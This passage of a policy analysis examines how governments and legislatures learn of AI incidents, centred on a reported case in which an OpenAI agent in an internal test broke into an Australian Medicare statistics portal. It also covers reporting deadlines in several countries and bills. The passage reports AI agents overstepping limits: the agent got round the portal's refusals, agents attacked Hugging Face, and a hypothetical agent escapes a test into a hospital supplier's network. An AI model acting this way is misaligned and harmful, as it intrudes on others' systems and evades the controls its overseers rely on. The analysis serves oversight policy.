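Published accounts disagree on two of these dates. Early coverage put the break-in on 18 June, but the tabled papers put it between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days but mixes a Californian date with an Australian one. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says the Guardian reported that OpenAI notified the government in mid-September. The email arrived on 10 September, but Services Australia did not confirm the flaw until 15 September,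 which may explain the later date.

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address that Services Australia provides for members of the public who find security problems. The agency's cybersecurity team, which checks the inbox daily, found the email almost 36 hours later. The team didn't start testing whether the flaw was real until after the weekend. Albanese called the way OpenAI notified the government "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have telephoned someone, but no law had designated an office to receive such reports. Albanese has since said that the new rules will set out a proper way to notify the government.

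OpenAI may have missed an easier chance to tell the government about the breach. Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story reposted by Head Topics. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

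Information moved slowly inside the government too. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office first heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute, launched earlier in the year, also learned of the breach on the ninth day. A representative of Gallagher's office had asked whether the agency had involved the Institute and suggested doing so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency replied that it had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. That was a sensible priority for a cybersecurity team, but it left the government's AI specialists out of the first days of an AI incident.

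Parliament appears to have learned of the breach at the same time as the public, when Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. Members of parliament questioned OpenAI at an inquiry hearing in October, but they received the internal correspondence only 60 days after the announcement, and only because Senator Fatima Payman had requested it.

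The correspondence also shows that officials wanted to control when the news came out. On 18 September, after OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether the company planned to publish this one. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, later replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. He had a legitimate reason to want time, because his team was still searching the server's logs to check OpenAI's account. The arrangement would also have let the agency and the company decide together when lawmakers found out, with no rule limiting how long they took.

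### What a deadline would have changed

California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline both run from roughly when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spotted the activity in August, and the tabled papers narrow this down to 12 August or earlier. The table below applies both deadlines to the possible dates. It includes 31 August because an outsider could not have ruled out that date before the papers came out.

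| If OpenAI discovered the breach on | Days until it sent notice | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 40 | 4 August (missed by 37 days) | 16 August (missed by 25 days) |
| 12 August | 29 | 15 August (missed by 26 days) | 27 August (missed by 14 days) |
| 31 August (ruled out by the papers) | 10 | 3 September (missed by 7 days) | 15 September (met) |

OpenAI would therefore have missed both deadlines whichever discovery date consistent with the papers is used. But if people had known only that it found the breach in "August", the company could have claimed to meet California's deadline. The more precise date became public because a senator asked for government correspondence.

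OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. If California treated the end of that validation as the moment of discovery, and OpenAI had finished on or after 26 August, its email would have met the 15-day deadline. The argument would be weaker under New York's reasonable-belief test, since a security team that has written up a break-in probably knows enough to meet that test.

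Neither deadline would have shortened the longest part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, almost two-thirds of the time between the break-in and the email. If the company had recorded the incident on 12 August and reported it 72 hours later, the government would still have learned of it 57 days after it happened. OpenAI found the breach only by searching through "billions" of evaluation and training runs, in a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the breach in Australia.

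This is a good reason to pair a duty to report with a duty to monitor. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The Department of Home Affairs has since ordered government bodies to take stock of their systems by March 2027, looking for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to the technology news site iTnews.

The delay of at least 29 days between discovery and notice still mattered, because the flawed portal stayed online. Services Australia took it down on 15 September, within hours of telling the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, about the incident. By then OpenAI had known how to break in for at least 34 days. Anyone else who found the same flaw in August could have used it. Head Topics reports that Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security, said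 in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, 72 hours is a long time for the owner of a vulnerable system not to be told.

Services Australia needed OpenAI to describe the flaw immediately so that the agency could fix it. OpenAI could have explained later why the agent had ignored the portal's refusals and whether other agents had done the same. Staged reporting would allow for both, provided that the first notice goes to the system's owner as well as to a regulator.

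### Would anyone have had to report it?

Under California's and New York's laws, OpenAI would almost certainly not have had to report the Medicare breach. It caused none of the harms that the laws' definition requires, and the accounts published so far describe an agent that got round a website's restrictions, not one that deceived OpenAI. The case for reporting it is therefore weaker than for the Hugging Face breach, which California's officials thought fell below the threshold.

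The EU's code of practice comes closer because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the portal had belonged to a European government and OpenAI had become aware of the breach on 12 August, its first report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before it actually wrote to Services Australia. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was not serious, and the attacked agency's "low" rating would have supported that argument.

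Marles called the incident's impact "relatively minor" but also described the incident as "utterly unacceptable". Both judgments are reasonable, since an agent that works around a refusal on a statistics portal might do the same on a system that controls payments or hospital equipment. But under a legal test based on harm, only the impact would count. To cover the Medicare breach, a law would have to define incidents partly by what the model did.

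It is less certain whether OpenAI broke any existing law. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Head Topics later reported that the agent had not broken any current law, which is more than the official record supports. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

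### The Rapid Review

In September the government set up a taskforce to review the breach and its own handling of AI-related cyber incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led this Rapid Review, which produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November the government published the recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not release the full review. Information Age reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

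Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note from an Australian law firm, describes three recommendations that bear on reporting:

- The government should consider mandatory reports on AI safety, with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour by models and cyber incidents involving agents.
- It should explore legal protections that would encourage companies to report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.
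- It should consider reforming the criminal law for cases of serious misconduct.

The first recommendation would fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. "Misaligned behaviour" means conduct that the developer did not intend, and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". A law that followed this wording closely would cover the breach both as misaligned behaviour and as a cyber incident involving an agent. It could also cover the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Models constantly do unintended things, most of them harmless, so drafters would need a further condition to exclude trivial cases. For example, the law could require that an agent entered someone else's system or tried to get past a security control.

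The criminal proposals include penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which could presumably apply to a company that hid an incident. The review also suggested an offence for a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from acting harmfully, if the model then did so. Burke defended the idea by saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence might make developers more careful, but it would also give them another reason to write defensive incident reports.

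This is why the review's interest in legal protections matters. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use certain information that companies disclose to them. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a parliamentary inquiry with members from both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October and recommended expanding them. Piper Alderman describe that proposal as covering information that AI companies disclose voluntarily. According to the firm's later note, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report went further. It proposed stopping regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must give to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity.

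Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company for what they found. In the Medicare case, they could have examined the logs Services Australia kept of its own server. Protection would matter more for an incident inside a company's network, where the developer may hold all the evidence.

### The plan of 10 November

The government went further than the review on the day it published the recommendations. The review had asked it to consider mandatory reporting, and ministers announced that they would legislate for it. Their plan would place six duties on every frontier AI company that operates in Australia:

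- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the Australian government of incidents "rapidly";
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose "significant penalties", while the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. British MPs recommended a similar split the same month, with scientists in one body and enforcement powers in another.

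The plan is not yet a bill, and its most important terms are undefined. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report "immediately", but the ministers' word was "rapidly", which could mean hours or weeks. Piper Alderman points out that the government has not explained what counts as an incident, which companies count as frontier developers or how large the penalties will be. The government had earlier aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, relaying ABC News. By November, it expected to announce further details by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027.

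The new regulator will also need people who can investigate what companies tell it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the government to set capability requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. The society has an interest in the proposal, since its members could fill those jobs, but its concern is fair because Services Australia needed five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it in an email.

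### Nothing for parliament

Under the plan, information would go from companies to the government. None of the six duties requires the regulator, the AI Safety Institute or a minister to tell parliament about an incident, promptly or in an annual report. The Rapid Review recommendations that Piper Alderman and Information Age describe likewise concern companies, government agencies and the criminal law. Parliament could read the safety frameworks that companies publish, but these describe precautions rather than failures.

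The Joint Select Committee came closer to giving parliament a role. Its final report, which makes 46 recommendations, calls for a standing parliamentary committee on AI and clear deadlines for incident reports. It also proposes embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and the committee's October letter proposed that such experts report the risks and incidents they found to the government. A standing committee would give parliament a permanent group of members who follow the subject. But unless ministers were also required to report incidents to this committee, it would have to learn of them as Senator Payman did, by asking for papers about an event that was already public.

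### The British government's case

The UK has put its effort into expertise. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained why in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He argued that Britain's laws to protect children in its early factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws, and he pointed to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than one hundred technical specialists.

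Narayan also argued that Britain cannot deal with AI alone, because companies distribute increasingly capable models openly and across borders. The government has therefore made AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely only on law.

The history supports him only in part. Factory inspectors had a law to enforce, whereas AISI has specialists but depends on companies' cooperation. Expertise helps an institute understand the incidents it hears about, but a developer can choose not to report one. Suppose an agent broke into an NHS statistics portal and, as in Australia, took no personal data. Data protection law would not require a report, because it covers breaches of personal data. AISI might learn of the break-in from a cooperative developer or from the newspapers.

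In October the government also added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the cybersecurity rules for essential services and their suppliers. In a November report, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted the lack of statutory powers to access models and the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the country's critical weaknesses.

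### What the two committees asked for

The Business Committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten such weaknesses and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a British society for technology law, summarises the evidence behind the report. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Former employees said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. This matters for incident reporting because a company that sets its own safety threshold also decides which failures to report.

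The committee wants developers to report near misses as well as incidents. Neither California nor New York requires reports of near misses, and Australia's Rapid Review proposed only to explore protections for companies that report them. The committee also wants protected channels for whistleblowers, who could alert officials to an incident that their employer had kept quiet.

A new regulator, separate from AISI, could act on what it learned. According to SCL, it could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a model's release and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks. The committee insists that the safeguards apply during development. That would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, which happened in an internal test of an agent not available to the public.

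The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had already called for legislation in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. The committee asks for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. It objects that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

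Its main concern is harm from decisions made with AI, rather than break-ins. It cites accounts of software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, and of systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI in a decision about them, so they cannot complain, which weakens any system that relies on injured people to report harm. A duty to report only sudden, dramatic incidents would do little to help them, because this harm can build up through thousands of ordinary decisions.

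Both committees want Parliament to legislate, but the Business Committee says more about what Parliament should know afterwards. It argues that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, while AISI supplies the evidence and the regulator enforces those decisions. In its view, companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and who acts when a developer breaches them. By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply is due by January 2027.

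## When should the government tell the legislature about an incident?

Neither California nor New York sets a deadline for officials to tell lawmakers about a particular AI incident. A bill in the US Congress would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify Congress when the danger is imminent or under way. US agencies have seven days to tell Congress about a major breach of their own computer systems. British ministers largely decide when to tell Parliament. A deadline of about a week, shortened to 48 hours for continuing dangers, looks workable if lawmakers from both parties receive the notice and a fuller account follows on a fixed date.

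### The Moran bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. Developers would have to report "reportable activity" to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of when they knew, or reasonably believed, that it had occurred. The Secretary would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the Secretary would decide which models and developers it covers.

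Reportable activity includes:

- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission;
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt at theft that had a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could substantially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety;
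- near misses that luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, kept from becoming serious.

Most of these require no injury or damage, and some require no event at all, because a developer would have to report a dangerous capability even if nobody had misused it. The Medicare breach almost certainly would not have been reportable under California's law. It probably would have been under this bill, if the bill had covered the model, because the agent got into a system without permission. The bill excludes behaviour that arises solely in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test involved researching public spending on medicine.

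Congress would receive much less than the Commerce Department. When a report presents "an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform the four party leaders in the two chambers and the chairs of six committees. These are the House committees on science, on energy and commerce, and on intelligence, and the Senate committees on commerce, on energy and natural resources, and on intelligence. The Secretary would also have to inform the same people of any supplementary report within 30 days of receiving it.

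Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about a first report if the danger has passed, but this may be a drafting mistake. The 30-day rule applies to reports under "paragraph (2)", and the bill has one paragraph (2) on supplementary reports and another that lists reportable activity. The natural reading is the paragraph on supplementary reports, because it is in the same subsection as the rule, but the drafters may have meant the list.

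According to Moran's press release, which the Gladewater Mirror published as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Congress would hear within 48 hours about, for example, evidence that a model can improve itself. Under the bill's text, however, that notice would be required only if Commerce concluded that the evidence pointed to an imminent or ongoing risk. Even the Hugging Face breach might not have required 48-hour notice, because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

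Reports would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Officials could not use them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could still act on evidence they found independently. The text contains no rule on what the ten recipients may do with the information, such as whether they may share it with other committee members or question the company in public. It also requires the Secretary only to "inform" them of a report, so a short phone call might be enough. It sets no penalty for a Secretary who misses the deadline.

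The bill, now numbered H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. In July, LegiScan's page on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no amendments. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

### Rival bills in Congress

The main alternative is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under the bill's reporting rules, Congress would get only a yearly account, starting by January 2028, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. State attorneys general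 who opted in would receive the developers' actual reports, so they could read about an incident months before Congress learned of it as part of a total.

In September, Obernolte hoped the committee would hold a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The office of Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked with him on the wider package, told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If federal rules replaced those laws entirely, state legislators could also lose their own annual reports.

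A Senate bill, S. 5601, is closer to Moran's approach. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours about anything that presents an acute national security risk. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the Armed Services committees of both chambers. The bill would apply only to companies that have or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total, but the Pentagon already has agreements with several frontier developers.

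Another House bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), would create a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. The House Science Committee's summary of the bill does not mention notice to Congress.

### Two existing duties to notify Congress

Congress has required prompt notice of computer incidents before. Under 44 U.S.C. 3554, part of a 2014 law on federal information security, an agency must notify several congressional committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has occurred. It must give them further information within a reasonable period. The White House's Office of Management and Budget defines the term in guidance, which includes incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, and breaches of personal data on 100,000 or more people.

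The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation missed this deadline in the first years after it took effect. In 2015 a departing employee copied sensitive files to a portable drive. The agency decided that the incident was not major, partly because it thought the risk of harm was low. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had applied the wrong test and should have notified Congress by 9 December 2015. It notified Congress on 26 February 2016, more than eleven weeks late, after the inspector general intervened. The House science committee then held hearings, and the agency reported several other breaches that it had not treated as major.

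This case shows that an agency, like a developer, can delay notice by how it classifies an incident, though one case can't show how often agencies comply. Congress learned of this breach because an independent official inside the agency had the power to check the decision. Neither Moran's bill nor the FRONTIER Act's reporting section gives anyone the specific job of checking whether Commerce has classified reports correctly.

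The 48-hour deadline also has a precedent in 10 U.S.C. 395, which requires the Secretary of Defense to give the congressional defense committees written notice of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours after it. The duty covers certain operations with effects outside places where US forces are already fighting, and it exempts covert action, which has its own reporting rules. If somebody leaks an operation, the Secretary must try to ensure that the committees hear of it immediately. The notices are generally secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many arrive on time or what the committees do with them.

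The military precedent gives only limited support to Moran's deadline of the same length, because the Defense Department carries out the operation itself and knows most of the facts before the 48 hours begin. The Commerce Department, by contrast, would have two days to understand a company's account of its own failure. The seven-day duty is a better model for most AI incidents, because an agency reporting a breach is also still finding out what happened. Both existing duties also send the notice to committees, which include members of the minority party, rather than to chairs alone.

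### How Parliament learned of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

British ministers can tell the Commons about a cyberattack in an oral statement and then take questions from MPs, but ministers usually choose when to make the statement. MPs can also request an urgent question. If the Speaker allows it, a minister must reply that day, as Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* explains. This helps only if MPs already know that something has happened.

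The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took down almost all of its public online services as a precaution. On Friday the Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, called it "a serious cyber incident" but would not discuss the cause, according to LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, criticised the government's digital security the same day. On Saturday the department confirmed a deliberate attack, as Pylas (2026) reported in *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. MPs could read all of this in the news.

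On Monday Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave Parliament new information when he told the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other Commons committees, that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street used the weaker word "suggested" that day. McFadden also told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI. Nobody explained whether AI had assisted human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself, or which agency had made the assessment.

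Four days is fast by British standards. Hansard's *Legal Aid Agency* (2025) records that the agency learned of an attack on its online services on 23 April 2025, and that a minister made a statement to the Commons on 19 May, 26 days later. Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025) reports that hackers broke into the Foreign Office's systems in October 2025, and that a minister confirmed it in broadcast interviews on 19 December, after The Sun had reported it. Ministers were quicker in 2024, when Defence Secretary Grant Shapps told MPs about a breach of an armed forces payment system that his department had identified "in recent days". He said he was withholding some details for national security reasons (Shapps, *Defence Secretary Oral Statement to provide a Defence Personnel Update*, 2024).

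The visible disruption probably explains much of the speed in the DWP case. Millions of people could not use their benefits accounts, so ministers had to explain why. The Foreign Office breach interrupted no comparable public service, and an AI agent that quietly copied files from a government server might not either. Timing also helped, because prime ministers appear before the Liaison Committee only a few times a year.

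Burnham also chose to tell the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A committee with a right to regular figures could have asked about the increase without waiting for the prime minister to raise it. Burnham wants governments to agree through the G20 that developers should quickly report incidents to governments and the public. The four aims LBC lists for him do not include a duty on governments to report to their parliaments.

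The attack raises a difficulty for laws that depend on developers' reports. On the day Burnham spoke, the authorities had not established who was behind it, according to the Associated Press (2026), and the government had not identified the AI tools involved. If the attackers used a commercial model, its developer might not have noticed, but the government knew within hours that something was wrong. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department's duty to notify Congress begins only when a developer files a report. It would be better for the duty to begin when the government learns of a serious AI incident from any source, including an attack on its own systems.

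### Is early notice worth the risks?

Legislators can do more about a decision while officials are still making it. When Burnham appeared, many Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) services were still offline. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack, and to backdate new claims "where appropriate". MPs could press ministers that week on what "appropriate" meant. If they had heard six months later, they could only have asked for compensation for people who had already gone without money.

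In the Medicare case, under a rule requiring notice within 48 hours of OpenAI's email, parliamentary leaders would have known by 12 September, while the flawed portal was still online and they could ask why. They found out 12 days later, at the same time as the public.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supports Moran's bill because identifying risks early lets leaders respond before incidents grow. This argument is stronger for the seven-day report to Commerce than for the notice to Congress, since lawmakers cannot repair a server or shut down a model. But they can ask whether officials have warned other likely victims, whether anyone has checked the company's account, and whether the response needs more money or legal powers. Those questions are often worth asking within a week, though rarely within hours.

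Leaks are a serious risk when an incident involves a flaw that nobody has fixed. Moran would reduce this risk by informing only ten people, and Commerce could leave out the technical details, which lawmakers seldom need. But very small groups struggle to act on what they learn. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. Each recipient of an AI notice should therefore be able to consult at least one cleared adviser with technical knowledge.

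Moran's choice of recipients also invites partisan use. A party that controls both chambers holds eight of the ten positions. Republicans hold them now, but Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming chairs are already promising investigations of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Republican administration might send very cautious notices to eight Democrats. Under the current Congress, the majority could instead keep most of the minority uninformed. Adding the ranking member of each of the six committees would bring the list to 16 people, eight from each party. Either party could still make political use of an incident, but neither would know much more about it than the other.

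Early information is often wrong or incomplete. In the Legal Aid Agency case, officials discovered on 16 May, more than three weeks after the first alert, that the attack was more extensive than they had thought. A notice sent in April would have understated it. Burnham's shift from "indicate" to "confirming" points to the opposite risk, that a politician will present a probable explanation as certain. An interim notice could guard against both risks by separating what officials know from what they suspect, naming whoever made the assessment, and giving a date for the next report.

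The follow-up date is important because without one, officials can leave a question unanswered indefinitely. On 30 November the Conservative MP Andrew Snowden asked what the DWP attack had cost. In a reply on 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood said the department had made no estimate. That was reasonable a week after the attack, but she gave no date by which it would have one. If a second notice were required after 30 days, MPs would at least know when to ask again, even if the notice reported no progress.

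Investigators sometimes have good reason to keep an incident quiet. Public disclosure might prompt an attacker to destroy evidence, though a confidential notice to a few lawmakers is less likely to. The law could allow a short delay if an official gives reasons in writing, as US rules for listed companies already do. A company normally has four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding the attack is material to investors, but the Attorney General can postpone disclosure, initially for up to 30 days, for national security or public safety reasons.

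The agency that suffered the breach, or whose response is in question, should not approve the delay. In the Medicare case, an outside official could have allowed Services Australia a week to search its logs and then required it to notify parliament.

### How the two clocks add up

Suppose that on 3 May 2027 a developer discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and is inside the network of a company that supplies software to hospitals. The table shows when lawmakers would hear about it under different rules, assuming the federal bills had become law, the incident met each rule's definition, and everyone used all the time allowed. The last row follows California's arrangement, with a report each 1 January.

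| Rules | Agency hears by | Lawmakers hear by | Days after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill, danger continuing | 10 May | 12 May | 9 |
| S. 5601, if the developer is a large Pentagon contractor | 6 May | 13 May | 10 |
| Moran's bill, danger over, supplementary report sent on 24 May | 10 May | 23 June | 51 |
| FRONTIER Act | 6 May | 1 January 2028 | 243 |
| 15-day developer report, then an annual report | 18 May | 1 January 2028 | 243 |

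Under the seven-day and 48-hour stages, the ten recipients would know by 12 May. They could ask that day whether anyone had warned the hospitals and whether the agent still had access. Under the 15-day stage, the state agency would hear six days later, but lawmakers would wait almost eight months. They would probably see the incident only as part of an anonymous total, long after the hospitals' systems had been repaired or damaged.

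The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report an incident to the agency within 72 hours, 12 days sooner than California does. But because legislators would learn of the incident through an annual report, Congress would hear no sooner than state lawmakers unless the extra days brought the incident into an earlier report.

The 15-day window can also cause an incident to miss the next annual report. If the developer discovered the break-in on 20 December 2027, its report would be due on 4 January 2028, three days after that year's annual report. Lawmakers might then hear nothing until the next one on 1 January 2029, 378 days after the discovery.

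## What should an annual report say about incidents?

A useful annual report would briefly describe each serious incident, explain its cause and the developer's response, and give lawmakers enough background to judge whether the yearly total is good or bad news. California and New York require much less. Their agencies must send "anonymized and aggregated" information, and in California a report containing a single number might satisfy the law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends Congress a fuller report on accidents involving radioactive material, and with a few changes its format would suit AI incidents.

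### What the laws require

The first report from California's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027. The law's text, as published on Counsel Stack, doesn't specify how far the Office must aggregate the information. It doesn't require a breakdown by cause or severity, or any recommendations.

New York's first report is due a year later. The reporting clause in New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires it to include anonymised information about incidents, anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any changes to the law that the office recommends, and other relevant developments. The clause leaves the level of detail to the office, so the report could be thorough or only two pages long. The office must "transmit" the report to the governor and certain legislators. A Senate announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety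 Bill Signed Into Law*, had said that the office would "publish" it, but the clause does not require this.

California's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers each year on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It has to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply to it. The list leaves out "critical safety incident", so the department has no duty to advise on that definition, which in the Office's view excluded the Hugging Face breach. New York's office would have to include any such advice it had in its annual report.

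Lawmakers could compare the incident report with the Attorney General's yearly report on warnings from developers' employees. If employees raised many concerns in a year when their companies reported almost no incidents, the companies might be reading the definition of an incident too narrowly. The comparison would be rough, because employees can report a danger before anything has gone wrong.

The European Parliament has no right to a yearly count of serious incidents. Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to tell Parliament and the Council each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need to change. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act every four years, starting in 2029. The article lists topics for these evaluations, such as the resources of national authorities, but does not include serious incidents. Members of the European Parliament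 who want to know about the incident reports that the Commission's AI Office has received have to ask, which they can do through written questions to the Commission.

No state had published a first report by August 2026. That month, California's register of agency reports showed no filing for the incident report (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) or the Attorney General's report (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on frontier AI. Neither California report was due yet. The register has a column for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read them.

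It is less certain who in the Legislature will read them first. In July 2026 the Assembly sent another of the Office's reports, on a grant programme, to its Committee on Emergency Management, according to the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026). If the AI report goes to the same committee, the privacy committee, whose chair questioned developers' compliance in August, may have to ask for a copy.

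The first report may also be very short. AI agents broke into several organisations during the year it covers, but the Office did not count the Hugging Face breach as a critical safety incident, so a truthful report could put the number of such incidents at zero.

### Six developers and nine incidents

Larger totals raise a different problem. Suppose that six developers are subject to the law and that they report nine incidents in a year, five of them at one company. The example is invented, but the number of developers is realistic. A detailed table might look like this:

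| Developer | Incidents | Incidents during internal use | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | May to July |
| B | 2 | 0 | March and October |
| C | 1 | 1 | June |
| D | 1 | 0 | November |
| E | 0 | 0 | – |
| F | 0 | 0 | – |

The table omits the companies' names, but anyone who remembers which one suspended its internal agents in July can identify Developer A. The companies can work out more than the public because each recognises its own row. Developer B, for example, has only five rivals to match with the other five rows.

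The Office could avoid this by reporting only that there were nine incidents, but legislators would then not know that five of them happened at one company. That concentration would be a reason to question the company, although it might have the best monitoring rather than the worst safeguards. If the incidents were spread evenly across the industry, they might instead point to a weakness in how all companies test AI agents.

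Some intermediate choices are better than either extreme. The Office could report that four of the six developers had incidents and that one of them accounted for more than half. That would show lawmakers how concentrated the problem was, but readers would try to guess which companies were involved and would often be right. Combining several years of data would better conceal the companies' identities, but lawmakers could no longer see changes from one year to the next.

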